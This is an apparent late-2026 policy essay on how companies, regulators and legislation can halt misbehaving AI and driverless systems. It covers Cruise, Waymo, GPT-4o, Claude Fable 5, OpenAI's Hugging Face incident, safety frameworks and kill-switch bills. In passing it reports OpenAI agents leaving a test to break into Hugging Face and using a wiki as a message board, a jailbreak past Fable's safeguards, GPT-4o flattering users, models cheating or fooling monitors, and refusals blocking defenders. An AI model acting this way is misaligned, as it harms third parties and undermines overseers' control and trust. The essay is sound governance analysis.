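Narayanan (2026) later qualified the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference. He said the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems building ever better AI systems. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it. Two months later, after the attack on Hugging Face, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) looked for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community, which had largely treated such incidents as a crisis for alignment.

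Those incidents show a gap in the original argument. Markets and regulators screen products, but OpenAI never planned to sell the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so there were no customers to reject it and it didn't need a license.

### Driverless cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is driverless cars. They compare Waymo, which is cautious and leads the industry, with three more aggressive companies. Uber had to sell its driverless car unit, Cruise closed, and Tesla faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. They think safety is part of the reason Waymo has done better than the others.

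The faults of Cruise's driverless cars were public well before California stopped them. In August 2023 one state agency let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours, although the city's fire chief had complained that the cars got in the way of her crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. Another agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles, asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

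On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV said that Cruise had first shown it footage that ended before the dragging, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the full video over a bad internet connection, but that nobody had told the officials about the dragging. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety.

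The DMV could act this quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate. It suspended that permission over one severe injury and Cruise's incomplete account of it, without having to prove in court that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers. Cruise would have had to satisfy the DMV before its cars could return. Two days after the suspension, the company halted its driverless cars in the rest of the country.

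General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. It blamed the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market. Narayanan and Kapoor think losing the permits was a big part of why Cruise had fallen behind. That is plausible, but four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had a parent, Alphabet, that could afford years of losses.

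In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Three of them had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo said that the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. But its cars had kept entering construction zones after earlier corrections. The DMV cited this as a reason for the ban, whereas people in Christiano's story, and at NASA before the Challenger launch, took each repair as a reason to continue.

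The order took effect on November 11 and covered only California. Waymo then also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it offered them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo had now halted freeway rides in California over safety twice that year. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

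Waymo's cars kept running on city streets. According to the company's own analysis, reported by Fortune, they are involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Cars with that average can still have a specific weakness around roadworks, which the DMV could address without taking a generally safe service off the road.

Both companies' cars seem to have misinterpreted their surroundings, so they were not clearly misaligned. But the DMV only had to see that a car had done something dangerous and might do it again, regardless of what the car was "trying" to do.

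### GPT-4o and the people who wanted it back

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that unintentionally made it flatter users. It praised bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

By OpenAI's own account, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like to hear that they are right. Some expert testers thought the update seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it did well on the standard tests and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The company later said this was the wrong decision and promised to let such misgivings block a launch even when test and trial results looked good.

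This withdrawal was easy. OpenAI needed nobody's permission and had the previous version ready to use. Embarrassing examples were all over the internet, and hardly anyone had had time to grow fond of the new version.

Removing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users missed the old model's warmth, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying customers. He later wrote that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology, and that removing old models so suddenly had been a mistake.

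OpenAI had withdrawn the model mainly to simplify its product, so the protesters did not overturn a safety decision. A company that believed a model was dangerous might have resisted them for longer. Still, the evidence of danger grew after OpenAI restored the model. Later that August, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had encouraged him. Other families filed similar lawsuits in November. OpenAI denied responsibility, and paying customers could still choose the model.

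OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, though given ChatGPT's size that could be hundreds of thousands of people. By then it had also given its newer models adjustable personalities, including warmer ones. Some people protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

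GPT-4o's agreeable manner made it risky, but was also a large part of why people loved it. Their attachment protected the model even though it had no plan to protect itself. A system that did want to stay in use could gain similar protection by being nice to people.

### The US government and Fable

On June 12, 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models three days after their release. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, offered to selected organizations that defend computer systems.

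The government was worried about how people might misuse the models, not about the models' own conduct. Amazon researchers had used a jailbreak to get around Fable's safeguards and have it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government used export controls, which are rules against giving foreigners sensitive technology. Its order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone.

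Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the government's letter did not detail its concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company thought the jailbreak was trivial because other public models could find the same flaws. It also argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone.

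Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it later supported the claim with tests. Every model it tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also wrote that government researchers agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong.

The company trained an additional filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos again. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on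 Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

The Fable case is strong evidence that a government can stop a leading AI model if it wants to. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and complied the same day. The government's legal power mattered because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government also acted on far weaker evidence than the committee in *AI 2027* had about Agent-4.

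If officials stop a model on weak evidence and the problem turns out to be minor, companies and the public may be slower to believe the next warning. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The same administration was already fighting the company over military uses of Claude, so people could reasonably suspect officials' motives.

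The government's worry was also unusually easy to settle, because officials could repeat the Amazon technique and count how often the new filter stopped it. They would have no such test for a model that might be misaligned in ways nobody had yet seen.

The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, but this did not restrict OpenAI's own tests, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

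### Could people stop a system that an economy or an army relied on?

These systems were all fairly easy to do without.

| System | How long people had used it | Who could stop it | What people could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flattering GPT-4o update | Three days | OpenAI | The previous version |
| Fable 5 | Three days | The US government | Older Claude models and competitors' models |
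| Waymo on California freeways | About a year | California's DMV | Human drivers, or Waymo on other roads |
| Cruise's driverless taxis | About 16 months of paid rides | California's DMV | Waymo and human drivers |
| GPT-4o | 15 months before its first removal | OpenAI | GPT-5, which many of its users disliked |

In each case, a single authority could order the system stopped. A government would probably have that power over a system its whole economy used, at least if a domestic company ran it, but not over systems run by companies abroad. The order against Anthropic did not affect Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was one of the models that could match Fable's demonstration.

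The DMV also did not need Waymo's cars to do its own job. An army that relies on an AI system is both the system's customer and the main judge of its safety. The Pentagon was defending its own supply when it helped argue for keeping Grok's data center open. A legislature or president could overrule the military but would depend heavily on it for information about how well the system worked.

Some systems were stopped even though they had no known victims. The danger was impossible to dismiss after a Cruise car dragged a woman, but the construction incidents that helped get Waymo barred had injured nobody, and Anthropic knew of no harm from the Fable jailbreak. In every case, people could trace a specific fault to a specific system. Tracing faults would be harder in an economy where thousands of AI systems set prices, approve loans and manage deliveries for one another. If food became expensive,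 officials might argue for years about whether AI was responsible, as they have about social media. In war, secrecy could hide a system's mistakes, and the victims might be foreigners whom voters never hear about.

A good substitute makes it easy to stop using a system. Militaries can have one too. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work from Claude to other AI models in about six months, during a war. Such a switch would not help if the other models had the same fault, which is likely if their developers all use similar training methods.

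Dependence is the most serious obstacle to stopping a system, but it does not always prevent a shutdown. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan got more than a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power. Fourteen months after the accident, every reactor in the country was off. Japan accepted having to save power and pay for a lot of imported fuel, even though most of its reactors had not failed. No AI system has yet been as important to an economy as those reactors were, so a frightened country might be able to give one up.

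Japan could do this because it still had gas, oil and coal power stations and people who knew how to run them. A company that replaces its accountants with AI usually doesn't keep the accountants in reserve. After ten years, many of them would have retired or forgotten the work, and few young people would have learned it. The government could still order the AI shut off, but companies would struggle to find people to do their accounts.

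## Safeguards that matter when the misalignment is already known

On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced some suspicious network activity to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents in the test broke into Hugging Face.

Under OpenAI's later rule, staff pause after a serious alert unless they can rule it out within 30 minutes, so it is clear what evidence triggers a halt and who orders it. Each pause is short, so the company loses little even if its rivals have no such rule. It would lose far more by stopping a whole model for months, and it may drop a safeguard that requires this if a rival keeps going.

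| Safeguard | If the AI hides its misalignment | If people already know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Better tests and monitoring | Can change the outcome by exposing the problem | Mostly add to the evidence, though they may show that a known fault is worse than it looked |
| Triggers set in advance | Do nothing until somebody finds a sign of trouble | Settle what to do before stopping becomes expensive |
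| Disclosure | Developers have little to disclose | Informs people who gain less from continuing |
| Independent investigation | Helps if somebody already has a reason to look | Can check whether a patch removed the cause |
| Power to halt | Officials see no reason to use it | Lets someone other than the developer stop the system |
| Liability | Encourages developers to look for hidden faults | Makes it costly to ignore a known fault |
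| Ability to do without the system | Helps people recover once they discover the deception | Makes stopping affordable |
| Agreements between rivals | Allow more time to look for hidden faults | Weaken the argument that someone else would carry on |

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Before a company has a valuable model to lose, it can decide what would make it stop development or deployment. Anthropic did this in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it reached a level without the required safeguards.

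The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do leading safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

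Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

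Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to continue is strongest. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

The promises also depend mainly on what a model can do rather than how it has behaved. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the rate of progress. For misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, Anthropic itself plans to describe their abilities, their tendencies and its monitoring in public risk reports. A long record of cheating would therefore appear in a report without requiring a halt.

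In November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. Under its current policy, outsiders must therefore review any risk report on such models that has significant redactions. Meeting the threshold does not automatically require a delay, and Anthropic could hardly claim the clear lead that would require one when OpenAI and Google are so close.

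The revised policy does have one useful rule for this situation. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies are creating anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must also approve. Anthropic must then compare its safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It can still conclude that another company would create the risk anyway, but it has to defend that conclusion to more people.

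OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. The framework retains OpenAI's promise to halt further development at the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards strict enough for that level. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject, and a board committee provides oversight.

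OpenAI may loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that loosening would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer, though staying more protective is a low standard if that developer is reckless.

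The promise to stop had its first serious test on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI decided that its upcoming Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities. The company's two-week pause in training shows that a threshold can delay a developer's work. But OpenAI itself decided when its new safeguards were good enough. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". So misbehavior seems to have contributed to the slowdown, although the framework doesn't specify how much misbehavior would require one.

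California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This could make voluntary promises enforceable, but both companies keep their compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI meets the requirement with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. Its promise to halt development is in the *Preparedness Framework*, so California may be unable to enforce it. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks if they publish a justification.

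### Telling people outside the company

Managers who want to keep using a model may find it harder to excuse a fault if outsiders also know about it. OpenAI's reporting framework, introduced in September 2026, lets any employee flag a suspected case of misalignment. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve other organizations, can take longer. Legal and security obligations can also delay the release of details.

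OpenAI says it will favor disclosure even when it is unsure how much an incident matters. This low threshold for evidence suits open misalignment because many early signs look trivial. But as Forlini notes, the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still keep cases to itself. An employee whose managers decide against disclosure can appeal only to more senior managers.

Suppose OpenAI's framework had existed on June 27 and somebody had flagged the network activity that day. On the fastest schedule, OpenAI would have published a report by about July 7, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. On the 12-day schedule, the report would have come out around July 15, after the attack was over. The framework would not have required OpenAI to stop the test in either case.

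Serious harm triggers most legal reporting deadlines. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm. Both periods start when the developer becomes aware of the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI did not report that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board, because it considered this a research finding without security consequences for anyone else.

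SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A loss of control counts if it injures or kills someone. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The events of June 27 would probably not have qualified.

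*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition, which counts any event that could have caused harm, whether or not it did. This would include many of the incidents that people now excuse because nothing bad happened. It would also produce far more reports, and regulators would need enough staff to read them.

A report of what an agent did may not explain why the agent did it or show whether a patch will work. METR therefore wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them closely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents at four companies in May 2026. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training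 data for similar behavior. They could then check whether particular training runs rewarded the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but the researchers whom OpenAI invited in August had six days. A developer must decide what to do with the model during the investigation. If the model keeps running until investigators finish, a slower investigation keeps it running longer, which gives the company a reason to delay handing over records.

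### Protection for the people who know

Employees often learn of misbehavior long before regulators do, so protecting them from retaliation is especially useful when misalignment is known inside a company. Anthropic's policy lets staff anonymously report violations of its commitments, and at least one recipient of these reports must be an executive outside the responsible officer's chain of command. Complaints about that officer can go to a board member. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also covers AI safety concerns and treats retaliation as misconduct.

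These policies rely on the company to police itself. SB 53 adds legal protection for employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or federal authorities, but it covers only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An ordinary engineer who happens to see an agent tampering with its records may not qualify. The law also doesn't specifically protect someone who goes to a newspaper, as the whistleblower in *AI 2027* does.

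Broader whistleblower protection would create risks. Employees can misread technical evidence, and a leaked description of how an agent escaped might help an attacker. A confidential route to a regulator with technical staff would reduce both problems, provided the regulator could act on what it learned.

### Who could order a halt

California's DMV could stop Cruise's driverless cars quickly because Cruise needed the DMV's permission to operate them. No American agency has similar power over AI models in general. When the government withdrew Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, it had to adapt export controls, which did not fit the purpose well.

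The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create an emergency power. Members of Congress have also proposed three broader bills, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| Bill | What triggers action | Who decides | Who has the burden of proof | Status |
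|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident, such as sabotage of a shutdown instruction | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary must find that an incident occurred, but the company has to obey before it can appeal | Introduced in July 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | The planned release of an advanced model | The new regulator | The developer, which needs approval before release | Not law as of December 4 |
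| FRONTIER Act | A finding that a model is dangerous | The new regulator | Apparently the regulator | Revised, but not law as of December 4 |
| SAFE AI Act | A finding that a model is dangerous, or a need to slow the growth of capabilities | The new regulator, with evaluators inside AI companies | Apparently the regulator | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would need the ability to shut the systems down and would have to report any listed incident within 15 days of learning about it. The list includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. It also includes cases without known victims, such as a system hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal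 its developer did not intend.

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a response in proportion to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but doing so would not suspend the order, and a request left unanswered for five days would be considered denied. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Ignoring the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

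This puts the burden in the right place when a system is dangerous and delay could cause harm. However, the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately look for faults. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill was drafted before the attack was disclosed. OpenAI's agents began in a test and then left it, so the company could argue that the exclusion applied. A regulator could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which did not include other companies' servers. Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside its test.

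The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, would put the burden of proof on the developer. The reverse happened before the Challenger launch, when engineers had to prove that the boosters would fail. But approval before release might not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The government evaluators whom the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies might see such a model sooner, although most of that bill's measures would not begin for 18 months.

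Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator could find it harder to say what a model had violated. A flexible rule could cover new kinds of misbehavior, but the developer would have more room to dispute it.

In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This test protects companies from officials acting on weak evidence or for political reasons. But people can see a model misbehaving long before they can prove that a catastrophe is imminent, so the government might not be able to block the model in time.

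An American shutdown order would not reach systems running in China, or every copy of a model that people had already downloaded. In August, Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, described the urgent threat as coming from "advanced closed-weight models", which a company keeps on its own servers (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A domestic order would at least work on those models, whatever foreign rivals did, though officials who feared those rivals might still be reluctant to give it.

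### The harm of stopping for a false alarm

A halt can also do damage when nothing is wrong. After the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its models in June, organizations that used Mythos to defend computer systems lost access to it for about two weeks. In July, Hugging Face's security team asked Claude models to analyze records of the attack on the company. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the team had to use a Chinese model instead, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes.

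When real breaches are rare, even a good detector's alarms can be mostly false. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks, and ten involve a serious breach. A monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags one in every thousand harmless tasks. It produces about 1,000 false alarms, or roughly 110 for every breach it catches.

Pausing after every alert would make sense if a breach did more than 110 times as much harm as a needless pause. That is easily true when the pause delays one coding task by half an hour, but it might not be when the pause cuts off a hospital's medication system. Fairly weak evidence should therefore be enough to stop a single task or withdraw an agent's access, while closing a whole service should require stronger evidence. The Kill Switch Act allows for this by directing the Secretary to consider responses ranging from slowing a system to shutting it down, and to weigh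 the risk to critical infrastructure.

Staff also get used to false alarms. Mowshowitz quotes a warning from an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" that people grow tired of reading about minor or imaginary problems and stop looking. The employee also asks whether every system should halt whenever its monitor fails. Under such a rule, a software fault in the monitor can stop all work, but without it, agents can run unwatched during a failure.

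Stopping only the flagged task can become a patch. Daniel Kokotajlo asked OpenAI whether it would just discard an agent's bad attempt and continue training, since this might teach the model to fool the monitor. OpenAI researcher Micah Carroll answered that the company was trying to be careful about this but had not settled the details. One solution would be to require a wider halt if the same kind of serious breach kept recurring after a fix.

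### Making developers pay

A developer may be quicker to stop a misbehaving system if it has to pay for the damage. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would cover harm to a company like Hugging Face, which had not bought the model and could not have negotiated a contract with its maker.

Under ordinary American negligence law, victims usually have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Open misalignment makes this easier, because a developer that has logged the same fault many times can't say the danger was unforeseeable. But this also gives companies a reason not to look for faults or record them. Lower penalties for developers that promptly report problems would help, and under the Kill Switch Act, voluntary disclosure would be a factor in setting some fines. Courts could also treat a failure to investigate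 obvious warnings as negligence.

Liability works poorly for harms larger than a company can pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $200 million to remove the risk, even though this would save society 50 times as much. Compulsory insurance could reduce the gap, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion either.

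Liability is therefore most useful for the many smaller breaches that come before a catastrophe. It applies whether or not a rival keeps deploying its system, and a careful developer may gain an advantage if a careless competitor has to pay damages. But a company that expects to win an enormous market could treat those damages as a business expense.

### Being able to do without the system

A government is less likely to order an AI shut down if hospitals and power companies would fail without it. The Kill Switch Act asks the Secretary to consider requiring that developers be able to move work to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. An earlier version is enough if a recent update caused the problem, as when an update made GPT-4o flatter users. If the fault is older, the work may have to go to a different kind of system or to people.

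Most of that preparation has to happen at the organizations that use AI. Banks in the European Union already face a similar requirement under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. But a bank could meet this requirement with a plan to switch to another AI company, so regulators would also have to ask how the bank would operate without any AI company.

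The cost of keeping some people in practice may be modest. Suppose AI cuts a company's accounting costs from $100 million to $10 million a year. If human accountants kept doing one-twentieth of the work, the company would pay $9.5 million for the AI and $5 million for the people, or $14.5 million in total. That is 45 percent more than relying on AI alone, but far less than before. Those accountants could not take over all the work right away, but they could check the AI's work and train others.

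A company that keeps such a reserve benefits from it whatever its rivals do, although it may lose business to competitors that don't pay for one. A law requiring all companies in critical industries to keep one would remove that disadvantage. Growing dependence on AI should trigger this safeguard, because by the time anyone finds a serious fault, the people who knew the old work may have left.

### Agreeing on a pace

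Developers often justify continuing by pointing to rivals, as the race model predicts. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research group GovAI, describes how developers could pause together if one of them discovered a dangerous model. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A joint pause would let the developer that found the problem report it without falling behind its rivals. But a developer that was already far behind would have a reason to exaggerate a danger, so someone independent would have to check the evidence. Competitors would also need to make sure that an agreement to hold back products did not break antitrust law.

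In July 2026, AI workers asked the US government to help make such coordination possible. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asks it to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By the next day, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

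The open letter from frontier lab employees urges international coordination to pace automated research, but does not ask for a pause. The signatories argue that no company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Coordination is a reasonable first step, because countries cannot enforce an agreement until they can check each other's progress. But the letter does not specify what evidence would lead to a slowdown or who would decide. OpenAI's statement of support, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, places the need for a slowdown "at some point in the future".

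In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, five state legislators (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on companies in September to negotiate a common pace immediately and let third parties verify it. They had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Such limits would rightly require developers to justify going further.

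The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, researchers find the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, take the geometric mean of those probabilities, and divide 1 by the result. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on how well models can predict text would set a minimum perplexity.

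Perplexity is a single number, so it is easier to compare across companies than a long safety argument. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. A model can learn from trial and error to hack computers or manage other agents without becoming much better at predicting text. If Kaplan is right, the limit could encourage the kind of training in which models have learned to cheat.

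Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on better measures, so the two companies disagree more about how to measure AI than about whether to set a pace. Nobody has settled who would judge a developer's safeguards, or what would happen if one company or China refused to join. The proposed limits depend on ability, so a model well below the limit could misbehave repeatedly without triggering it. Labs could correct this by adding a rule that if a serious kind of misbehavior returned after a fix, no developer could pass the next limit until independent investigators had found the cause.
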